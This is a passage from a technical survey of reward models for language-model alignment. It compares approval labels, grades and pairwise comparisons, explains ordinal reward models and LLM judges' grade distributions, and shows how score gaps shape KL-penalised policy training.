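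Direct choices can test the 86% prediction. It assumes that people's standards vary as much as their impressions of a recipe, as if they compared each recipe with an imaginary one that is barely good enough. Other assumptions fit the same approval rates but predict different choices:

- If everyone agrees that the mild recipe is better and people differ only in strictness, it wins every time.
- If the standard is fixed and only impressions vary, independently and following a normal distribution, it wins 77% of the time.
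- If the hot recipe divides people, the mild one could lose. The 60% who approve the hot recipe might all like it more than the mild one, which would then win only 40% of the time.

A result near 100% would therefore suggest that people differ in strictness. A result well below 77% would suggest that their tastes differ or that they look for different things when they compare, and in either case no single score can explain both the approvals and the choices.

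An approve or reject label doesn't record how good an answer is, and the degrees in these scores come from noise in the labels, as they do with pairwise choices. If every annotator applied the same standard without error, a decent recipe and a superb one would both get 100% approval, and the labels would only sort answers into two groups. When annotators are noisy, the approval rate falls gradually as answers get closer to the threshold. A model can learn these rates even from one label per answer, provided it groups similar answers sensibly.

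Feedback from real products is harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that users copy or "like" an answer only if they approve of it and bother to act. Suppose 90% of users approve of one answer and 10% of those users click, while 60% approve of another and 20% of those click. The first answer gets clicks from 9% of all users and the second from 12%, so the answer that fewer users approve of looks better.

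Some training methods contain a threshold that doesn't come from approval rates. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels with a logistic loss on the reward minus a shift $\delta$. It sets $\delta$ halfway between the average reward of the approved responses and that of the rejected ones. The paper shows that this loss is never smaller than the pairwise loss, and that for any one pair the gap between the two losses is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the pair's rewards. The shift therefore helps training on single labels imitate training on pairs, but it may not match the reward at which people begin to approve. Sun and colleagues instead turn comparisons into labels for single responses, by training a classifier to predict whether a response wins. A score of zero means that the response is as likely to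 win as to lose against the other responses in the data, which may all be bad.

### Do people's grades match their choices?

HelpSteer2's grades agreed well with its comparisons, but the same annotators gave both in one sitting. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover had annotators grade single answers from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, choose the better of two answers or call them equal. The order implied by the grades differed from the direct verdict in 58% of 500 comparisons.

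That figure overstates the conflict because it counts a pair as inconsistent if both answers got a 6 and someone then preferred one of them, which we should expect with coarse grades. People also disagree with each other when they all compare answers directly. A fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even though cases where just one side said "equal" counted as half an agreement.

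Some of the mismatch does seem to come from the format, so grades differ from comparisons in more than having a zero point. Bansal and colleagues describe annotators who gave a higher grade to the denser answer but chose the more accurate one when they compared the two. The format also affected which training method looked better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its grades, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the picks by direct choice, the choice-trained model led the original language model by 11.2 points and the grade-trained model led it by 5.3. When people graded the picks instead, the leads were 4 and 5 points.

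### Grades against comparisons in training

HelpSteer2 made the first well-matched test possible in 2024 because it had both grades and comparisons for the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained one model by regression to predict a helpfulness grade from 0 to 4 with as little squared error as possible. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 92.7 for one weighted by preference strength. They conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them.

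However, RewardBench only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't test whether a model's scores have a meaningful zero. The advantage of grades is that developers can interpret a score on its own. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful", so a developer can discard every training example below 3. The best comparison-trained model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and those scores can only rank answers to the same prompt. The comparison form allowed one absolute judgement, that neither response was valid, but Wang and colleagues excluded those labels.

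A year later, several of the same researchers trained a reward model on yes-or-no verdicts in *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They started from written feedback on pairs of responses. A language model extracted principles from each comment, such as clarity or accuracy, and noted whether the response satisfied them. The reward model learned to answer "Yes" or "No" for a given principle, and its score is log P(Yes) − log P(No), the same log-odds as in the approval model. The team removed the 13.8% of verdicts that were "partially", reasoning that words such as "slightly" mean different things to different annotators. Any gradation in the score therefore comes from how confidently the model predicts yes or no.

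| Training and test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes/no on helpfulness alone | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes/no on many principles, one chosen for each part of the test | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| The same many-principle model, always asked about accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |

The second row is the fairest test of approval against comparison, and the lead there is small. It may partly reflect cleaner labels, since all three annotators had to agree on which side of the line between "mostly" and "slightly" helpful a response fell. The larger lead in the third row depends partly on which principles the researchers chose, including "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions. When they always asked about accuracy, the advantage over the helpfulness model on JudgeBench disappeared.

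The zero point of such a model's scores also depends on the mix of labels. In this dataset, 64.6% were "yes". Including every "yes" twice would double the odds and so add log 2, or 0.69, to each score. An answer with 40% approval would move from −0.41 to 0.29. *RLBFF* treats imbalance as a roughly constant shift that policy training mostly cancels out. That is fair for training, but the shift matters when people use zero as the line between good and bad.

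Recent results outside text are mixed. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares an image reward model trained on grades from 1 to 5 with one trained on pairs, and finds that the model trained on grades leads to better images with fewer artifacts. It attributes this to the information in absolute grades. Another possible reason is that an average grade can't exceed 5, which limits how high the policy can push its scores. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, the best small model's outputs correlated with human ratings at 0.42 when it scored single items and 0.55 when it compared pairs. But the two figures measure different tasks, because single scores must also put unrelated items in the right order. The reward model in *Think Before You Score* (2026) learns from both grades and pairs, but scores images one at a time during policy training, partly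 because this takes less computation. Sixteen images need 16 single scores, whereas comparing them all takes 120 pairs, or 240 judgements if each pair appears in both orders.

### The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) presents the most developed attempt to get an absolute scale from comparisons. It introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which gives a probability to each grade from 1 to 9. A language model receives the prompt, one response and a scoring guide in which 1–3 is bad, 4–6 is normal and 7–9 is good. OPRM takes the model's probabilities for the nine digits as the next token and rescales them to sum to 1. The final score is the average grade, weighted by these probabilities.

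To learn from a choice, the model works out how likely a grade drawn for the chosen response is to exceed a grade drawn for the rejected one:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sum_{i>j} p_{\text{chosen}}(i)\,p_{\text{rejected}}(j).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose people prefer condolence message A to message B, and the model splits A's probability evenly between grades 6 and 7 and B's between 5 and 6. A has the higher grade in three of the four equally likely combinations and ties with B in the fourth, which counts against the model, so the probability is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. Moving 0.1 of A's probability from grade 6 to grade 7 raises the probability that A has the higher grade to 0.80. In general, shifting probability for the chosen response from grade $k$ to $k+1$ raises its chance of having the higher grade in proportion to the probability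 that the rejected response has grade $k$.

This pushes chosen responses up and rejected ones down, towards 9 and 1 according to the paper, but the push ends once the two distributions no longer overlap. For example, grades of 2 and 1 predict the choice perfectly, as do grades of 9 and 8. Any relabelling that keeps the grades in order leaves every prediction the same, so the choices don't determine which grade an answer deserves. At this stage, the absolute meaning of the grades can come only from the scoring guide and from what the language model had already learned about quality and numbers. Averaging the grades also assumes equal steps between them, which the choices don't establish.

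The second stage adds a label of good, normal or bad for each response. In its basic form, this stage limits the sum to combinations in which both grades fall in their labelled regions. If A is good and B is normal, A must get 7, 8 or 9 and B must get 4, 5 or 6. In the example, the sum falls from 0.75 to 0.5 because half of A's probability is on 6. Training can raise the sum to 1 by moving that half into the good region.

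Once both responses' grades are in their labelled regions, however, a 7 counts as much as a 9, and training no longer widens the gap between the two responses. The researchers correct this with a step they call region flooding. It adds more combinations of grades in which the chosen response scores higher, so that the permitted combinations form a triangle instead of a square. The drawback is that some grades outside the labelled regions now count as well. Developers don't have to label every pair, because they can still use the first method for pairs without quality labels.

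For general data, GPT-4o scored the responses on several qualities. The researchers averaged these scores and divided them into three levels. They also marked wrong answers to math and coding problems as bad. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence in a quality level and how often that level is right.

| Measure | Before quality labels | After quality labels |
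|---|---|---|
| Average on four benchmarks | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| RewardBench | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| PPE Correctness, which has checkable answers | 66.1 | 67.3 |
| Right quality level | 81.0% | 90.9% |
| Calibration error | 10.6% | 5.2% |

Training with the level labels left the average score for picking better answers almost unchanged, but greatly improved absolute judgements. Learning from choices alone also helped with absolute judgements, since the underlying language model chose the right level 69.6% of the time before any reward training. GPT-4o supplied the training levels and also helped check the test levels, so some of the gain may come from learning GPT-4o's boundaries between levels.

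In an example from the paper, a model must judge two solutions for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. A Bradley-Terry model scores the correct solution, 50, at 0.03 and the wrong one, 250, at −2.70. OPRM with quality labels scores them at 8.06 and 3.13. Without further context, a reader could infer from the OPRM scores, but not from the Bradley-Terry scores, that one solution is good and the other is close to bad.

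In another test, experts selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses, and the quality labels moved the scores of the good ones into the 7–9 range and the bad ones into the 1–3 range. The set had no middling responses, so the test doesn't show whether the model can recognize one. Changing the score regions to 0–3, 4–5 and 6–9 moved the benchmark average by only 0.1 points. The researchers take this as evidence of robustness, but a misplaced threshold would barely affect results on benchmarks that test how responses are ordered.

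Replacing the OPRM loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. The team also tested labels from six human experts who judged role-play dialogues. On 500 new questions, the response that OPRM scored highest was good 55.8% of the time, compared with 53.4% for a Bradley-Terry model that used the same labels as weights, a difference of 12 questions.

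### Sampled grades and ratings without thresholds

Exact grade probabilities are hard to compute for a model that writes a critique before grading, because each critique may lead to a different grade. *IRPM* (2026) samples several critiques and grades for each response, then compares every grade for the chosen response with every grade for the rejected one, so four samples of each give 16 comparisons. Like OPRM, it estimates this kind of probability and learns from choices that don't determine how high the grades should be.

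Z-Reward, a reward model for images, learns from both grades and pairwise comparisons. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (not the paper of the same name on lotteries) describes how a large model uses reasoning to produce a distribution over grades, and a smaller model learns to predict that distribution directly. The large model picked the image people preferred in 89.6% of comparisons, and the small one did so in 88.6%. These figures again measure only whether the models rank images as people do, so they don't show whether the predicted distributions match the grades people would give.

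Learning from ratings doesn't guarantee a threshold either. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, ask people to rate robot movements, for example as bad, neutral or good, because someone who only compares two poor movements can't report that both are poor. Their method takes one movement from each class, ranks the three by predicted reward, and penalizes the mean squared difference between rank and rating. Swapping the bad and neutral movements, for example, gives a penalty of (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. They prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that keep the classes in order.

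The new method deliberately leaves out the boundaries between classes. An earlier method fixed them in advance and pulled every movement towards the middle of its class, which could rule out the true reward function. The new method did better in a study with eight people. They chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12, which is a good reason not to impose common boundaries. But a developer who wants to know which movements are good must find the threshold afterwards, from where the movements rated "good" begin.

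### Language-model judges that average their grades

Averaging over possible grades also works for a judge with no special training. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared taking the most likely grade, which is the usual practice, with taking the average. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 settings. When GPT-4o graded single answers from 1 to 9 without first writing an explanation, averaging raised its RewardBench accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

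Much of the gain from using the average grade comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the average was higher for the right answer 72% of the time. For example, a judge's most likely grade might be 7 for both answers, with most of the remaining probability on 8 for one and on 6 for the other. The effect is larger for OPRM, which loses 8.7 to 17.5 points when it reports only its most likely grade.

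Asking judges for an explanation first narrowed the spread. GPT-4o's standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale, because the explanation had mostly settled the verdict before the judge gave a grade. In 30 of 40 settings where researchers averaged the judges' scores, accuracy was higher without the explanation. All four judges were 2024 models, and newer ones may gain more from reasoning first. In *RLBFF*, a judge trained to reason before answering yes or no scored 86.2 on RM-Bench, compared with 83.6 for the model that answered immediately, but the two were built on different language models.

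Averaging also makes a judge's grades more consistent with its own pairwise choices. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the grades Llama-3.1-70B gave on a five-point scale conflicted with its pairwise verdicts in 23.3% of cases, including those where it graded two responses equally but preferred one of them. Averaging over a 100-point scale reduced this to 14.9%. They also prove that two different distributions can have the same most likely grade but different averages. Distributions with different most likely grades can also have the same average, which then hides the difference.

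### What a spread of grades can mean

These two answers have the same average grade, 5:

| Grade | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Second answer | 45% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 45% |

The first answer is middling, and hardly anyone would call it good or bad. The second could be a mathematical proof with one doubtful step. The proof is probably either excellent or useless, and the model is uncertain which, so checking the step should move nearly all the probability to one end. The second answer could also be a poem that some readers love and others hate. More information about the poem wouldn't narrow the spread, and a survey should find about 45% of readers at each extreme.

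A spread over neighbouring grades may also represent a value between them. A model limited to whole grades can express 6.5 by putting half its probability on 6 and half on 7, which is why averaging picks up slight differences. The same split could come from doubt about which grade applies, or from two groups of people with slightly different standards. An approval rate of 50% is ambiguous for much the same reasons as a preference model's output of 50%.

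The OPRM paper treats a wide spread as uncertainty and several peaks as disagreement between annotators. The proof shows that uncertainty can also produce two peaks, so the shape can't distinguish the two causes. The quality labels gave OPRM little information about disagreement, because the general ones came from averaged GPT-4o scores and the role-play ones required at least two experts to agree. To tell disagreement from uncertainty, researchers would need to collect many people's grades for the same answer and check whether the predicted spread matches the spread of those grades.

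The distinction matters when someone acts on the spread. As a future refinement, the OPRM paper suggests subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, such as a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 0.1, the first answer keeps a score of 4.98 and the second falls to 3.56. This caution is sensible for a doubtful proof, but for the poem it ranks mediocre verse above something that nearly half the readers love. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a similar penalty raised RewardBench accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. But RewardBench has one correct winner for every pair, so it can't measure the harm the penalty does when people legitimately disagree.

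## What the scores of existing reward models show

A downloadable reward model usually comes with no explanation of what its scores mean. Researchers can investigate by having the model score selected texts and comparing those scores with people's judgements.

### Scoring every word in a vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma scored about 256,000 tokens and models built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Nine of the ten models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench.

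The models' scores had no common zero or unit. The average token scored 16.6 on one model and −30.4 on another, though most tokens are nonsense as answers to the question. Two successive versions of one developer's model averaged −30.4 and −9.3. The difference was more extreme in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), where a measure of occupational bias was 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another, mostly because their units differ.

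Even within one model, equal gaps in score can have unrelated causes. In a small Gemma-based model, "wonder" scored 4.09, "love" 4.34 and "LOVE" 4.59. Putting "love" in capitals raised the score as much as changing "wonder" to "love".

Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All ten models' rankings of the tokens correlated positively but varied a lot. The models also scored more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of them. The average τ was 0.55 between two models, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, and 0.29 between a model and the volunteers, which means they agreed on about 65%. The volunteers don't represent the public, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. Still,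 the models disagree with each other too much for all of them to be measuring the same thing accurately.

When asked for the greatest thing ever, most of the models separated positive words more finely than negative ones. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with AFINN-111, a list in which experts rate the emotional tone of words from −5 to 5. In eight of the ten models, a one-point increase in rating raised the score more among positive words than among negative ones. Nine models did this when the question said "best" instead of "greatest". When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and the models on average separated them more finely than positive words, though only five models did so individually. Uneven spacing between AFINN's ratings could explain the first result but not the reversal, because the list was the same for both questions.

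The reversal also makes sense if a score measures how well a word answers the question. Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, while "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both. If the score measured how good the thing itself is, the ranking for "worst" should have been roughly the reverse of the ranking for "best". At the bottom of one Llama-based model's list, fragments of code appear next to names of minority groups, which Christian and colleagues suspect occur mostly in the rejected examples of the training data. So a very low score may mean that an answer is harmful, irrelevant, or similar to text annotators rejected for some other reason.

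### "Good", "great" and "excellent"

Nobody seems to have tested whether reward models rank "good", "great" and "excellent" in order, let alone whether they space them evenly. The vocabulary study doesn't settle this, because "excellent" is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The closest work is on ordinary language models. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to "good but not awesome" than to "awesome but not good", which tests the order of the words but not their spacing. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) studies how language models turn ten degree words into numbers when following an instruction.

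A direct test would be fairly easy to run. People could sort answers into "good", "great" and "excellent", and researchers could check whether a reward model's scores rise from group to group and how far the groups overlap. Even spacing would be harder to assess, since the words' meanings don't require the step from "good" to "great" to equal the step from "great" to "excellent".

### Score gaps on pairs that divide people

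In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of answers on which people reasonably differ. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert score gaps from a small public reward model, popular at the time, into choice probabilities. For each of 150 pairs, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. In one example about the best season of the year, the model gave "fall" an 85% chance of beating "summer" and a 68% chance of beating its synonym "autumn".

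Padmakumar and colleagues then trained a model with a margin based on estimated disagreement. They had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair $n = 10$ times and set

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2},$$

where $k$ is the number of judgements for one of the two answers. A unanimous verdict gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. The table shows how closely each model's probabilities matched the annotators' estimates. "Error" is the average difference between the two.

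| Pairs | Correlation, original | Correlation, with margin | Error, original | Error, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several acceptable answers (106) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 26 points | 23 points |
| One correct answer (44) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 16 points | 16 points |
| Answers that are paraphrases (26) | 0.63 | 0.65 | 18 points | 16 points |

The original model's gaps were clearly less accurate where several answers were acceptable. The benefit of the margin is less certain. The largest gain, a rise in correlation from 0.47 to 0.66 on pairs from PRISM, is based on only 25 examples. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7. Padmakumar and colleagues also compared a downloaded model with one they trained themselves, so differences between the training runs may explain part of the change. The margin also can't directly shrink the gap on a contested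 pair, because it only widens the gaps on pairs where the judgements agree.

The human figures in this study are estimated choice frequencies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) comes closer to measuring preference strength, because 25 people judged each of 500 pairs and could mark a preference as strong or weak. It compares their judgements with the score gaps of six leading reward models and four language-model judges. The two correlated less on pairs that people found similar in quality, and on pairs they disagreed about.

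Part of that drop is arithmetic. Suppose a model's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.6. If we keep only items whose ratings are half as spread out, and the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.35, though the model is no worse at judging those items. These correlations also reflect both whether the model picks the right winner and whether it gets the size of the gap right. Researchers could use the same data to test the two separately.

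### Wide gaps as a sign of confidence

There is better evidence that reward models choose correctly more often when the gap between scores is wide. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on users' reactions in real conversations. Its accuracy on pairs from RM-Bench rose as the researchers excluded pairs with small gaps. They then fitted two constants to convert gaps into probabilities, and the probabilities differed from the model's actual accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that among models on RewardBench 2, those whose scores convert into more accurate probabilities also tend to pick the best answer more often.

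But a gap that is well calibrated in this sense measures confidence about the winner, not preference strength.

### Other sources of a gap

Some of the difference between two scores may reflect how common the words are rather than value. In the vocabulary study, all ten models gave higher scores to more common words when the question was about the best thing, and seven did when it was about the worst. Positive words are common in English, so Christian and colleagues also controlled for emotional tone. The effect then remained in only two models for the "best" question but appeared in eight for the "worst" question.

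A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models. On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data, and it already appeared in the word probabilities of the original language models. If a Llama-based model scores "freedom" well above "love", part of that gap probably comes from the original language model.

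For longer answers, *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, a confident tone and sycophancy among the attributes that can bias a reward score. These are hard to separate from quality by observation, because a longer answer may also be more complete, so researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this by scoring the same response under two prompts that differ only in a demographic word. A widely used reward model gave higher scores, on average, when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black one, or a man instead of a woman. Since the response was the same, its quality as a piece of writing can't explain the difference.

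### Comparing scores across prompts

Training a reward model on choices between answers to the same prompt doesn't make its scores comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Poolwise* that people's ratings on HelpSteer2 varied between prompts by little more than chance would produce. But differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores. On the older HelpSteer data, the share was 26% for people's ratings and 45% to 65% for eighteen models' scores.

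Some of the extra variation reflects response quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of the six models to pick the top 30% of HelpSteer responses across all prompts. People had rated the selected responses 3.20 to 3.33 on average, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then used separate responses to estimate each model's average score for each prompt, and subtracted it from the model's scores. This left the order within every prompt unchanged, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the averages they subtracted must have contained some information about quality.

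This held even for the three models trained on pairwise choices, which lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. Generalization between prompts probably explains this. An evasive answer to a hard question resembles evasive answers that lost comparisons on other prompts, so it gets a low score even if every other answer to that question is just as evasive.

A fixed threshold for "good" is still risky. A threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% of responses for five of the six models. The two datasets contain responses from different sources, so some of the increase may reflect better responses. A developer would need new human ratings to find out how much.

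A model can also rank answers to the same prompt well without its scores being comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on HelpSteer with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without the target ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly within prompts, against 75.3% for those with it, but selected responses that people had rated 0.12 points lower.

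### How language-model judges use a grading scale

A judge that gives grades from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 has labelled thresholds, but many judges use only part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges grade the chosen and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts. On the ten-point scale, chosen responses nearly always averaged high grades, often above 8, and even rejected responses averaged between 7 and 8 with some judges. When judges graded the same response ten times, even the most consistent ones gave their most frequent grade only 70% to 80% of the time.

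The table shows how two of these judges graded the pairs, taking GPT-4's preference as the right answer.

| Judge and scale | Better response higher | Tie | Worse response higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With more grades available, both judges tied less often but also made more mistakes. About 72% of the reduction in Llama's ties became correct rankings, compared with about half for InternLM, which is no better than chance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten grades per response from two more recent judges, both Claude models, and still found that 27% and 36% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, though some of those responses may have been equally good.

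Grades can also cluster on a few non-adjacent numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked models to rate the negativity of political advertisements from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. The scores they derived from people's pairwise comparisons had no such pattern. The exact distribution of those human scores depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption about noise, but two separate clusters of advertisements would still be visible under that assumption.

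Other judges compress their grades toward the middle of the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when the human grade for an essay rose by one level, the judges' grades rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level on average. Noise in the human grades accounts for some of this, since when one human rater's grade rose by a level, another's rose by only about 0.50 of a level. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found strong compression on a Brazilian exam marked from 0 to 1,000, where judges gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. It also found compression in two of four other sets of essays, but none in the third and the opposite in the fourth. A correction fitted on one task may therefore make the grades worse on another.

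Compressing scores preserves the order of answers but can remove most of the distance between "good" and "very good". Rescaling may not restore that distance, because the choice of scale can change the judgements themselves. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, across six benchmarks, LLM judges agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and least closely on one from 0 to 10. Yet *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) observes that researchers commonly treat grading scales as equivalent once converted to the same range.

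## How policy training uses or discards degree

A compressed or unevenly spaced reward scale matters only if the distances between scores are used. Some ways of using a reward model discard those distances, and others convert them directly into probabilities.

### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N sampling, a policy generates N answers to a prompt and the software returns the one with the highest score. The condolence messages first had scores of 1.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 2.0 for C, so the software would return C. It would do the same if C's score were 1.3 or 2,000. *Whether or Where?* (2026) includes a proof about best-of-N that uses only the ranking of the scores, so its results hold under any change to the scores that keeps their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly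 is always optimal for best-of-N.

This method only needs to judge which answer is better. Unless the developer adds a threshold, it returns the best of eight answers even if all eight are terrible, just as it would if all eight were good.

A softer version of best-of-$n$ does use the distances between scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method that picks one of the $n$ answers at random, favouring those with higher scores. As $n$ grows, its output approaches that of the penalised training described next.

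### How a penalty turns gaps into odds

Standard policy training maximizes the average reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, we can combine the two terms:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\tau\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;=\; -\tau\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}.$$

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$ don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper set of probabilities:

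$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z}.$$

The objective is then $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\tau\log Z$. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives this derivation for a penalty of 1. For any two answers, $Z$ cancels:

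$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the starting model was equally likely to write each of the three condolence messages, the trained model writes C 76% of the time, A 15% and B 8%. Raising C's score from 2.0 to 3.0 doesn't change the ranking, but it increases C's share to 96%.

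Adding 10 to all three scores changes nothing, because every $e^{r/\tau}$ grows by the same factor. The same holds for any constant added to all the scores for one prompt. Penalised training therefore can't use a score's absolute level ("good") or the ratio between two scores ("twice as good"). Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\tau$, so the overall unit matters only in combination with the penalty. Training does use the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

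If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds that one is chosen over the other, so the policy shifts according to how often an answer is chosen. With $\tau=0.5$, a 99% preference multiplies the policy's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the other by about 9,800, whether the losing answer had a spelling mistake or a dangerous dose of painkiller.

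The sizes of the score gaps also determine how training divides KL divergence between prompts. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) states that training with a KL penalty is equivalent to finding the best policy within a fixed limit on KL divergence. Suppose two prompts each have two answers, which the starting model writes equally often. The gap in scores is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and $\tau$ is 1. The better answer's share rises to 95% on the first prompt and 73% on the second, and the first prompt uses about four-fifths of the total divergence. If a reward model ranked both pairs correctly but swapped the gaps, training would use most of the divergence on the wrong prompt.

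Developers sometimes change the gaps between reward scores on purpose. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies an order-preserving function to the scores before training. With untransformed scores, a policy trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness usually did poorly on one of them, and the transformation reduced this problem. *InfAlign* (2024) finds that the best transformation also depends on how people will sample from the finished policy, for example by best-of-N. So the gaps that are most useful for training need not be the ones that best represent how much better people think one answer is than another.

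### Small gaps and slow training

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the optimal policy, which real training only approaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that nobody computes the exact optimum by listing every response, and that PPO is one way to approximate it. The size of the reward gaps affects how fast the policy approaches the optimum.

Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow if a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce, even if the model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales with the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the bound tenfold.

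Razin and colleagues tested how the spread of a reward model's scores affects policy training. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used another reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. One of the reward models they tested ranked every pair correctly but had its scores squeezed together. Five others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly but spread their scores more widely. With all the models adjusted to a common scale, the policy trained on the squeezed scores improved more slowly. Across the models, score variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement after one pass through the data, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations come from a handful of models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect. With longer training, the true gains of policies trained on the inaccurate models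 levelled off sooner and could reverse.

This is a good reason not to judge reward models by accuracy alone. But it isn't evidence that training needs meaningful gaps, because wide gaps speed up training whether or not they match what anyone means by "much better".

### Dividing by the spread within a group

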